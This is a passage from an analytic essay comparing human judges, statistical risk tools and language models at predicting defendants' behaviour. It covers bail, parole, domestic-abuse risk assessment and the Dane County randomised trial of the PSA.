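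The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation in which the model re-ranked all defendants, including those judges had jailed. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with crime unchanged. A city could have either gain or some of each, but not both in full. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, so the 24.7% figure doesn't measure the fall in offences such as robbery.

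Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and this simulation has to rely on guesses about how those defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much riskier they were than their records suggested, including a very pessimistic one, and still found potentially large gains. The selective labels objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the finding that judges ranked defendants badly, which doesn't depend on those guesses.

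They trained a second model to predict what a judge would decide, instead of what a defendant would do. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model copies the judges' general habits but leaves out much of their inconsistency from case to case, which suggests that this inconsistency was making their decisions worse.

### Mistakes that a judge's values cannot explain

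A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have predicted his behaviour accurately. Perhaps the defendant is the only person looking after two children, and the judge thinks the risk is worth taking. If researchers treat each risky release as a bad prediction, they will count differences in values as errors.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose New York partly because the law there told bail judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. But the judges may have considered other things too. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they often treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. They may have given the charge too much weight as a predictor, or they may have cared more about what a man accused of robbery might do on release than about whether he would return to court.

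*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) analysed the same city's records with a test that allows for such differences. The researcher first decides which of the defendant's characteristics, such as race and age, might affect the judge's values. The test then compares defendants who share those characteristics but differ in their predicted risk of missing court.

Suppose a judge releases some young defendants from the highest-risk tenth, and half of them miss court. She jails others of the same race and age group from the lowest-risk tenth, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 20% of these would have missed court. If she was willing to release the first group, she should have released the second. Private information doesn't explain the pattern, because she had already used whatever she knew to choose the people these rates describe. Being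 strict or lenient doesn't explain it either, because no single level of tolerance for risk fits both choices.

In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan applied this test to the busiest 25 of 265 judges. Each of the 25 had heard at least 5,000 cases. Twelve failed the test, and five still failed after a correction for running it 25 times, so he estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. When he allowed the judges' values to depend on the seriousness of the charge as well as race, the figure was 32%, so a concern about serious charges does not seem to explain the mistakes. Both percentages are minimums, since some of the judges who passed may make mistakes that the test cannot detect.

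The worst mistakes all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth. The judges treated these two groups as closer in risk than they were. One possible reason is that judges use fewer facts than they claim to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

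Rambachan then simulated automating the decisions of the judges who had failed the test. Because of selective labels, he compared outcomes under worst-case assumptions. Automating only the decisions about the highest- and lowest-risk defendants never did worse than the judge alone and did up to 20% better. Automating all of these judges' decisions was often better too, but could be up to 25% worse, depending on how bad an unnecessary detention is considered to be compared with a missed court date. Automating the decisions of judges who had passed the test could also make outcomes worse. A likely explanation is that judges have useful information, missing from the model, about the less extreme cases.

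This is a problem for the claim that an algorithm should answer every numerical question. Whether a defendant will miss a court date is about as numerical as a question in criminal justice can be, yet the New York evidence supports automating that forecast for only part of the caseload. The evidence is also limited to bail. Sentencing judges have to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so it is much harder to infer their predictions from their decisions.

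The result also depends on which algorithm a court would use. The New York researchers built their models from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas most courts that use a tool have a short checklist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a Wisconsin trial published in 2025, the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did. Yet NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that in one US city, 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame algorithms' failures mostly on people building them badly, for example by overlooking what judges know and are trying to achieve. They may well be right, but a court still has to decide whether to use the particular tool it has.

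### Re-arrest as a measure of crime

Outside New York, most comparisons use re-arrest as the outcome, and this can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose two men are equally likely to commit a burglary after release, but one lives where the police catch 60% of burglars and the other where they catch 20%. A model trained on arrest records will give the first man a higher score. When tested against the next year's arrests, the model will look more accurate than a judge who correctly rated the two men as equally likely to reoffend.

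Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that the policing that leads to re-arrests for low-level crime is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods. All the re-arrest figures for COMPAS have this weakness, including those in the experiments with online volunteers.

The facts that go into a tool can be wrong as well. Berk (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, points out that police may charge someone with a more serious offence than he committed in order to help prosecutors bargain for a guilty plea. They may also record the wrong date of birth if they ask the suspect instead of checking his driving licence. Berk believes that data problems like these cause most of the inaccuracy and unfairness, and he calls the algorithm "faultless". But a defendant can still get the wrong score if the data are wrong.

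Going back to judges would not remove these errors, because judges read the same criminal records. A judge can sometimes discover that an old arrest was a mistake, but only if somebody tells her. A better reply is to test tools on outcomes that depend less on the police. The New York studies mainly used missed court dates, so the objection only slightly weakens their findings. Rambachan got similar results when he counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. The problem is still serious for tools that predict reoffending, and a high AUC for re-arrest is weaker evidence than the same AUC for missed court dates.

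### Unequal errors between racial groups

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely to have been labelled low risk. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, describes these errors as more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white ones.

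Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest regardless of the defendant's race. Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. A tool labels each person in two groups of 100 as high or low risk, and more people reoffend in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High-risk people who reoffended | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
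| Low-risk people who reoffended | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| False positives among non-reoffenders | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negatives among reoffenders | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In both groups, a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low-risk label means a 20% chance. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are about four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B.

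Better programming could not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, and *v* the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. Let FPR be the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Reoffenders with a high-risk label make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and non-reoffenders with that label make up (1 − *p*)FPR. Since *v* fixes the ratio between these two numbers,

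FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same *v* and the same FNR but reoffend at different rates (*p*), their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positive errors or identifies no reoffenders.

A court could reduce the false positives in group A by setting a higher threshold for that group. It would then release some people from group A while jailing people from group B who posed the same risk. Whether that is fairer is a value judgement, and Berk is right that no technical solution exists. He also criticised ProPublica for paying too little attention to the conflict between different kinds of fairness. Still, people in group A who were wrongly labelled high-risk have a reasonable complaint, even if the label is accurate on average.

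The formula also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk, because it uses only the numbers in each category. Unequal error rates alone therefore do not show that a judge would be fairer than a tool. There is also direct evidence of unfairness by judges. In a 2018 study that Ludwig and Mullainathan describe, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang looked at defendants whom judges had released but had come close to detaining. Black defendants in this group were re-arrested less often than white ones, which suggests that judges had required Black defendants to be safer before releasing them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the model could reduce crime or jailing while reducing racial disparities.

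Studies of the tools themselves are only partly reassuring. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. This conclusion relies on whether a score means the same thing in each group, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and the invented example would pass that test.

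Whether a label means the same thing in both groups depends on how officials measure reoffending. If the 50 and the 30 in the table are re-arrests, and the police are quicker to arrest people in group A, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing. A high-risk label would still mean a 60% chance of re-arrest in each group, but a lower chance of actually reoffending in group A than in group B.

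## Predictive fact-finding: how well do people and language models do it?

Even for bail, the case for automation is only partial. One response is to have formulas predict missed court dates and people predict whatever depends on messages, testimony or a promise about where someone will live. This division assumes that people are good at the less numerical kind of prediction. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, although usually on tasks that are easier to score than a judge's.

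### The broken leg

The best argument for human judgement over a formula is the broken-leg problem, Meehl's example of a professor with a broken leg who won't be going to the cinema tonight. A formula could take the fracture into account only if somebody had recorded the habits of many cinema-goers, including some with broken legs. A person can predict this correctly the first time she meets the problem, because she has private information (the fracture) and the general knowledge to see what it implies.

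Private information and general knowledge should both matter more as questions become less numerical. When the question is whether a man will threaten his partner, nearly every case may include a "broken leg", a fact specific to the case that should change the prediction, and a formula that ignored such facts would ignore most of the evidence.

The argument depends on people recognising real broken legs. Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 defendants will come to court, and a judge overrides it in 40 cases because of a fact she has noticed. In ten of these she is right that the fact is decisive, and all ten defendants miss court. In the other 30 the fact is irrelevant, and only three miss court. Her overrides correct 13 mistakes and create 27 new ones, so she would have been more accurate if she had followed the formula every time.

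With yes-or-no forecasts, overriding the forecast helps only if the official is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. An official who gives probabilities can make a change with less certainty, because she can raise the estimated risk that a defendant will miss court from 10% to 30% and still expect the defendant to appear.

Asylum cases show how far people can differ on this kind of question. Judges have to predict what would happen to applicants if they were sent home, often mainly from the applicants' own accounts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though the cases had been assigned at random. Some judges may demand a higher risk than others before they grant protection. But if the differences come from how judges read the evidence, they can't all be reading it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi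 also cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, meaning that they become less likely to decide a case one way because they decided the previous one that way, even though the previous applicant's case is no evidence of whether the next applicant is in danger.

### Telling lies from the truth

A judge who has to predict from testimony needs to know whether to believe it. In the invented bail hearing, the plan to stay across town is worth little if the defendant's brother is lying about having a spare room.

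Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled studies of more than 24,000 people who tried to distinguish lies from true statements without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. People whose jobs involve judging honesty did no better than anyone else.

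If 100 liars and 100 honest people gave evidence to someone with this average ability, she would disbelieve 47 of the liars and 39 of the honest people. About 55% of the people she disbelieved would be lying. Before she heard them speak, the chance that any one of them was lying was 50%, so she would have learned very little from her impression.

Computers do better on written or transcribed statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, after adjusting for the balance of lies and truths in each dataset. Language models scored about 1.2 percentage points lower than older statistical methods, but models trained specifically on examples of lies and truths did a little better than the older methods. The reviewers searched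 the literature in March 2025, so these results provide little evidence about newer language models.

An accuracy of 74% would still be a poor basis for rejecting a witness. If one statement in ten is a lie, and a program is right 74% of the time about both lies and truths, only about 24% of the statements it flags will be lies. Loconte and colleagues found that the models adapted badly to such imbalances. When 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one class, the models' accuracy averaged about 84%, lower than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

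The statements in these studies also differ from what a court hears. About 42% of the reports involved fake reviews, and only 12% used lies that researchers could fully verify. Accuracy dropped by an average of nearly five points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset. Some models trained on lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions, which a judge needs to detect when a defendant promises to stay away from someone.

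Real lies may also be mixed with a lot of truth. A defendant might describe the whole evening accurately except for who threw the first punch. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on lies embedded in otherwise true statements. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama-3 with extra training on the task, was right 64% of the time. Simpler methods scored between 55% and 62%.

Judges can do more than watch a witness speak. They can compare an account with phone records, ask the brother for his tenancy agreement or let a lawyer question him, so the 54% figure is probably too pessimistic about fact-finding as a whole. It does count against the popular idea that a judge learns something important from seeing a witness's face. People also detect lies more accurately when they have a method. Loconte and colleagues report accuracies of about 70% for trained coders who score a statement's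 content against a list of criteria. Accuracy is 71% with interviews designed to make lying mentally harder, compared with 56% with ordinary interviews. These gains come from gathering and coding evidence better, and don't depend on a natural talent for judging character.

### Professional judgement with a checklist

Psychologists have tried to keep the benefits of a checklist while leaving the conclusion to the assessor rather than a formula. In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, considers how they apply to this person and then decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The HCR-20, a widely used guide for assessing the risk of violence, lists 20 factors covering history, current mental state and future circumstances. The assessor does not have to add up the ratings, so a single alarming fact can justify a judgement of high risk.

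Structured professional judgement is a sensible compromise, but the evidence doesn't show that it beats a formula. In *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2009), Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled results from 118 samples. Converted to AUCs, their averages for predicting new sexual offences are roughly 0.68 for statistical scales designed for that purpose, 0.63 for structured professional judgement and 0.62 for unstructured judgement. Few of the studies tested structured judgement, so its small advantage over unstructured judgement is uncertain.

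For violence in general, the choice between statistical scales and structured judgement may matter less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 review of nine instruments in 13 countries, which found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. The instruments included both statistical scales and guides for structured judgement. Most of the accuracy seems to come from using a checklist of relevant factors, whether a person or a formula draws the conclusion.

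### When staff change the score

Probation and prison services provide a more direct test of the broken-leg argument. Many of them let staff override a tool's risk level after meeting the offender and reading the file. Researchers can check whether the original or the adjusted level better predicted reoffending.

Stephen Wormith and colleagues studied staff overrides of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a successor to the LSI-R, in Ontario in 2012. Staff mostly used overrides to raise the risk level, and did so more often for sex offenders than for others. The adjusted levels predicted reoffending less accurately than the original ones, especially for sex offenders. Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent studied the same tool in Quebec in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018) and also found that overrides made predictions less accurate.

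American federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. In 2016, Thomas Cohen and colleagues found that officers overrode its risk rating in about a tenth of cases, nearly always to raise it, and that the people moved up reoffended at rates closer to those of their original risk group than to those of their new one. Cohen and others later published *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* (2020).

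These results count against the broken-leg argument, though perhaps less than they seem to. Federal policy allowed overrides for whole categories of people, including sex offenders. An officer who raises the risk level of everyone in a category is applying her own rule rather than responding to something unusual about an individual, and a formula is likely to be better at rules. The studies would be more informative if they separated these overrides from those based on a particular fact, such as a threat made the day before.

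Some overrides may be evaluative judgements rather than predictions. An officer can agree that a man has a 5% chance of committing another rape and still want to supervise him closely because of how terrible that would be. That judgement is reasonable, but if she records it by changing "low risk" to "high risk", the next official to read the file will think she has made a forecast. An agency could avoid this confusion by recording the risk and the level of supervision separately.

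Some evidence supports overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a minority of bail judges who do better than the algorithm when they depart from it. But a service that lets all its staff override the algorithm will get the average result unless it can tell who has this skill.

### Domestic abuse in England and Spain

Human judgement ought to have an advantage in predicting domestic abuse, because the victim knows the suspect, an officer can speak to her at home, and a criminal record often leaves out most of what he has done to her.

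Most police forces in England and Wales adopted the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) questionnaire. Its 27 questions cover subjects such as strangulation, stalking, recent separation and how frightened the victim is. The officer uses the answers and their own judgement to grade the risk as standard, medium or high. DASH is therefore close to structured professional judgement, although the assessor may be a tired patrol officer working in someone's home.

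Jeffrey Grogger and colleagues compared officers' risk gradings with machine learning in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (2021), using records from Greater Manchester Police. The gradings were less accurate than a rule that used only the overall rate of repeat violence. Most cases had no recorded repeat, so this rule amounts to predicting that nobody will be violent again, and overall accuracy is a harsh measure of officers who are trying to find a dangerous minority. But the officers did no better than the rule on the more relevant measure, because violence recurred at about the overall rate among the cases they had not picked out as dangerous.

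Grogger and colleagues then gave a machine learning model the answers to the DASH questions. It did better than the officers when missing a dangerous case was counted as worse than raising a false alarm. This suggests that the officers collected some useful information but combined it badly. A model based on two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the DASH answers hardly improved it. The interview with the victim therefore added little to what police records already contained, although it had seemed to be the main advantage of the human method.

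Victims may know useful things that the questionnaire doesn't capture. A frightened woman may not answer honestly while her partner is in the next room, and an officer may tick "no" without asking properly. The College of Policing has since developed a shorter questionnaire for officers at the scene that focuses more on controlling behaviour. Grogger and colleagues suggested using criminal history to decide which calls to answer first, and designing a more sensitive questionnaire for officers to use when they arrive.

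Police protection can also distort the comparison by changing the outcome. If police grade a woman as high-risk and then protect her, the attack they predicted may never happen, and a correct grading will look like a false alarm. Suppose 100 women with the same recorded facts each have a 40% chance of another assault if nobody helps. Police help all of them, and only ten suffer another assault. A model trained on these cases will give similar women a risk of 10%, and a force that relied on it might withdraw the help that was lowering their risk.

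Statisticians describe this problem by writing Y(0) for the outcome a person would have without help. The police need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help given the recorded facts, but an ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever officials did. A common solution is to train the model only on people who received no help. This works if, among people with the same recorded facts, those who received help would have fared the same without it as those who didn't receive it. That is doubtful in domestic abuse cases, because officers give more help to women who seem to be in more danger, partly for reasons that aren't recorded.

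Analysts who ask a language model to build a risk tool may get no warning about this problem, or may get a warning and still receive a faulty tool. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a problem, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and asked them to write prediction software for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the child-welfare programs from the six older models dealt with the effect of past decisions, while 23% of those from the five newer models did. In 86 of 150 child-welfare responses from the newer models, the explanation acknowledged the issue but the code did not fix it. With full instructions, between 99% and 100% of the programs were correct, and the newer models usually needed only a description of how help affected the outcome. Zhang and Coston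 did not test police data, but a police force could easily make the same mistake.

Spain gives the formula a larger role. Since 2007 its police have used a national system called VioGén, which turns an officer's answers to a set form into a risk level. The level determines what protection the victim gets. Officers can change it, but they accepted the computer's level about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024). The newspaper also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

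Those deaths show that a low score does not mean a woman is safe, but we can't tell from them how accurate the system is. Suppose 90,000 women have low scores and one in 10,000 of them is killed, while 1,000 have high scores and one in 200 is killed. Nine women in the low-risk group and five in the high-risk group will be killed, even though a woman in the high-risk group is 50 times as likely to be killed. To judge the system, we would need to know how many women were at each level and how many killings police prevented.

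The 95% figure is equally hard to interpret. It may mean that the score was nearly always reasonable, or that officers didn't want to be responsible for changing it. Officers who never look for unusual facts that the form leaves out can't correct the score for them. In January 2025 Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk level, so police no longer tell any woman in the system that they have found no appreciable risk. This may stop some officers from dismissing a case, but it doesn't make them better at spotting what the form has missed.

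### Giving the case file to a language model

A language model can use testimony that nobody has reduced to categories. If it has the whole file, it can connect a message such as "See you on Sunday" with an assault the previous Sunday, even if nobody designed a variable for that combination. It also has some general knowledge about "broken legs", the rare facts that should override a formula's prediction. So language models may share both of the advantages that people have had over formulas.

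An early study, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with people and COMPAS at predicting reoffending. On their own, the models did no better than either, and their answers resembled the people's more than COMPAS's. They became more accurate, and sometimes outperformed people, when the prompt included COMPAS scores or human decisions, but the researchers still considered them too inaccurate for practical use.

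More recent work suggests that a language model adds little when it gets only the facts that a statistical tool would use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) added a model's predictions of reoffending to a statistical analysis of defendants whom a court had assigned to different judges. The predictions explained nothing beyond what the recorded variables already explained. Those variables were themselves poor predictors in this dataset, so they may have held little information about reoffending for the model to use. A language model was also less accurate than the judges when tested on the Wisconsin bail cases.

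Text can make a large difference, though. In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied about 2,600 people in low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest. As part of their therapy, residents wrote each other short notes praising good behaviour or criticising bad. The researchers had more than 200,000 of these notes and knew who had returned to prison within three years (22% of the women and 25% of the men).

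They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to convert the notes into lists of numbers that represented their meaning, so nobody had to decide beforehand which features of a note mattered. They then trained another model to predict reincarceration from those numbers. The AUC was barely above 0.5 with only the facts known when residents arrived, but rose to between 0.70 and 0.72 with the notes, which is about as good as published figures for COMPAS.

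This is strong evidence that ordinary writing can contain predictive information that a form doesn't capture, but weaker evidence about court files. Residents wrote dozens of notes over an average stay of about four months, whereas a bail judge may have three text messages. The notes were also part of a therapy programme. If residents learned that their notes affected their release, they would probably write more carefully, and the old patterns might no longer be predictive. Nobody asked experienced staff to make predictions from the same notes, so we can't tell whether the model was better than people at predicting from them.

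Laqueur and Copus ran the experiment closest to a real decision, in *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026). They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess the risk of re-arrest. For comparison, they used a machine learning model trained on about 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. It resembles a model they had built earlier from the records of people paroled in New York between 2012 and 2015. The earlier model's variables included age, sentence, prison type and previous arrests, according to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023).

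GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, predicted re-arrest better than this statistical model, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for the task. This result is striking because GPT-5's task was closer to that of an expert who reads the file, and for 70 years researchers had mostly found that formulas predict better than such experts.

I would not rely on it yet, mainly because 113 cases is a very small sample. If 40 of the 113 people had been re-arrested, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.10. The best of seven models is also likely to look somewhat better than it is, because its rank is partly due to luck. Selective labels are a problem here too.

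It's also not clear how much GPT-5 contributed to this result. Parole commissioners had chosen the questions, pressed the prisoner on weak answers and perhaps shown in the transcript what they thought of him. In Meehl's terms, people gathered the evidence and the model combined it. A system that had to conduct its own hearing might do much worse. The model also had only a transcript, without the prisoner's face or tone of voice. That may have been an advantage, since people learn little about honesty from watching someone speak.

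Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. Suppose it rates a prisoner as high-risk and gives an unrealistic housing plan as the reason. If his lawyer then produced a signed lease, the prediction might stay the same because it had depended on something else. A board therefore couldn't use the explanation to check whether the prediction was based on a broken leg or on noise.

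People also give reasons that don't match how they seem to have decided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on American trademark cases, in which courts claimed to weigh up to 13 factors but appeared to use two. They also cite a 1975 study of bail judges who said they considered many facts about the defendant but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge's stated reasons are therefore not good evidence that she weighed the facts as she describes, though they can be useful even if they don't accurately describe her thinking, for example when a higher court reviews them.

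### AI judges and jurors

Several well-known experiments test whether a language model can do a judge's or juror's job. Most provide little evidence about prediction, because no fact about the world determines whether an answer was right.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave like the judges by changing the prompt.

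*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a later experiment in which judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no such mistakes. Posner didn't think this made the models better judges, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

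Whether he is right depends on the task. If a court is estimating how likely a man is to threaten a witness, its sympathy for him is noise unless it reflects something about his future behaviour, so a model that ignored sympathy would have an advantage. But sympathy may be a legitimate consideration when the court is deciding how harshly to punish him. In both of Posner's experiments the participants received the facts and had to apply the law, so neither shows whether a model would have believed the right witness.

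Mock juries come closer to fact-finding. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) introduced JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases in which language models play jurors with different backgrounds and respond to emotional statements by the defendant. The simulated jurors tended to stick to their first impressions. Their decisions also depended on ideology or affinity with the defendant. The defendant's statement could help or harm him. Psychologists have reported similar patterns in human jurors.

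A lawyer might use such a system to rehearse a closing speech, but a model that accurately imitates a biased jury is a bad fact-finder because it reproduces the jury's bias. JuryBench also combines the background and the evidence into a single stage and does not fully simulate cross-examination, which might show a real jury that a witness is unreliable.

Other researchers score models by how closely they match past decisions. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human rulings in 150 sexual, drug and violent cases. This comparison can show whether a model would be consistent with current practice, but not whether the prisoners it recommended for release would have reoffended.

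The difference can be large. Suppose a parole board makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about reoffending and gets 65 right. A model that agrees with the board every time will also get 65 right. A model that disagrees in 20 cases will get 85 right if the board was wrong in all 20, but only 45 if the board was right in all of them. So a model that agrees with the board 80% of the time could be a much better predictor than the board or a much worse one.

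Some research on lying has the same weakness. Loconte and colleagues describe datasets of trial transcripts in which researchers infer who lied from the judge's decision. A program trained on those labels could become very good at predicting whom judges disbelieve, even when the witness is honest.

A fairer test would give the same transcripts to parole commissioners and a language model, ask each for a probability of re-arrest, and compare both estimates with what happened. Laqueur and Copus have done about half of this by comparing language models with a formula. Researchers could do the other half with the same 113 transcripts, though they would need many more to get a clear answer. To run a similar test on threats to a witness, they would first need a way to learn about the threats that worked.

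## What happened when judges were given risk scores

Courts that use risk scores usually leave the decision to a judge, so even an accurate score may not improve decisions. To measure a score's effect, researchers have to compare decisions judges made with and without it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the official deciding on bail received a PSA printout only when the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew the next number.

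The official was a court commissioner acting as a bail judge. He mainly chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant has to pay before leaving. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). With or without the printout, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The printout added the three PSA results, the criminal record used to calculate them and a recommendation from the Decision-Making Framework, a table that combined the scores with the county's own policies.

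The best-known analyses cover 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, counting only each person's first hearing. One is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It compares the commissioner's decisions with the recommendations, which staff calculated for every case, even when he would not see them.

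| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Decision more lenient than the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
| Decision harsher than the recommendation | 89 | 70 |

The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout made him neither stricter nor more lenient overall. It did change which defendants got cash bail, and it raised his rate of agreement with the recommendations by about six percentage points. He still departed from them in a quarter of cases, usually by being more lenient than recommended.

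### Counting errors that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues defined two kinds of error to find out whether the changes were improvements. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended court and not been arrested again if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. Researchers can't count false positives directly because of selective labels.

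Random assignment gets around this problem because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would attend court on a signature bond. If the printout leads the commissioner to give fewer of these people signature bonds, it must also lead him to set unnecessary cash bail for more of them. Researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there were in either group.

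Imai and colleagues' counts of missed court dates illustrate this. Without the printout, 218 of 943 people (23.1%) got a signature bond and missed court, compared with 221 of 948 (23.3%) with it, so false negatives rose by 0.2 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and attended court fell by 0.6 points, from 487 of 943 to 484 of 948, so false positives rose by about 0.6 points. On these counts, total errors rose by 0.8 points.

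That is far too small to distinguish from chance. A simple calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about seven points, so the printout could have made the commissioner modestly better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics. They found no significant change in errors about missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants separately, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. The commissioner also didn't become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override.

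The complete trial had the same result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises results from all 30 months. The printout changed some decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he didn't, and most of the difference was people who got cash bail of $500 or less instead. But 28% of people in the printout group had a new arrest or charge, compared with 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues found no significant effect on missed court dates, violence, days in jail or racial fairness.

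They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high missed-court scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way on either.

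If the estimate about bail is right, even perfect predictions would have prevented few missed court dates, because the commissioner had little power to change what people did. In that case, the definition of an error also makes cash bail look better than it is, because it counts setting $300 bail for a man who will miss court anyway as a correct decision, even though the only effect may be to cost him $300.

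### How many judges took part

Accounts of the trial differ on whether one person or several conducted the hearings. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) refers to "one judge's track record", while Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says that "Commissioners" had the PSA in half of the hearings. The accounts differ because one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to Greiner and colleagues' interim report. Others may have stood in for him, but the results mostly describe his decisions.

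The trial's 1,891 cases provide some evidence about how Hanson responded to the PSA, but they are close to a sample of one for judges in general. A judge who was worse at predicting might have gained more from the PSA, and one who trusted it more might have made more mistakes by following it.

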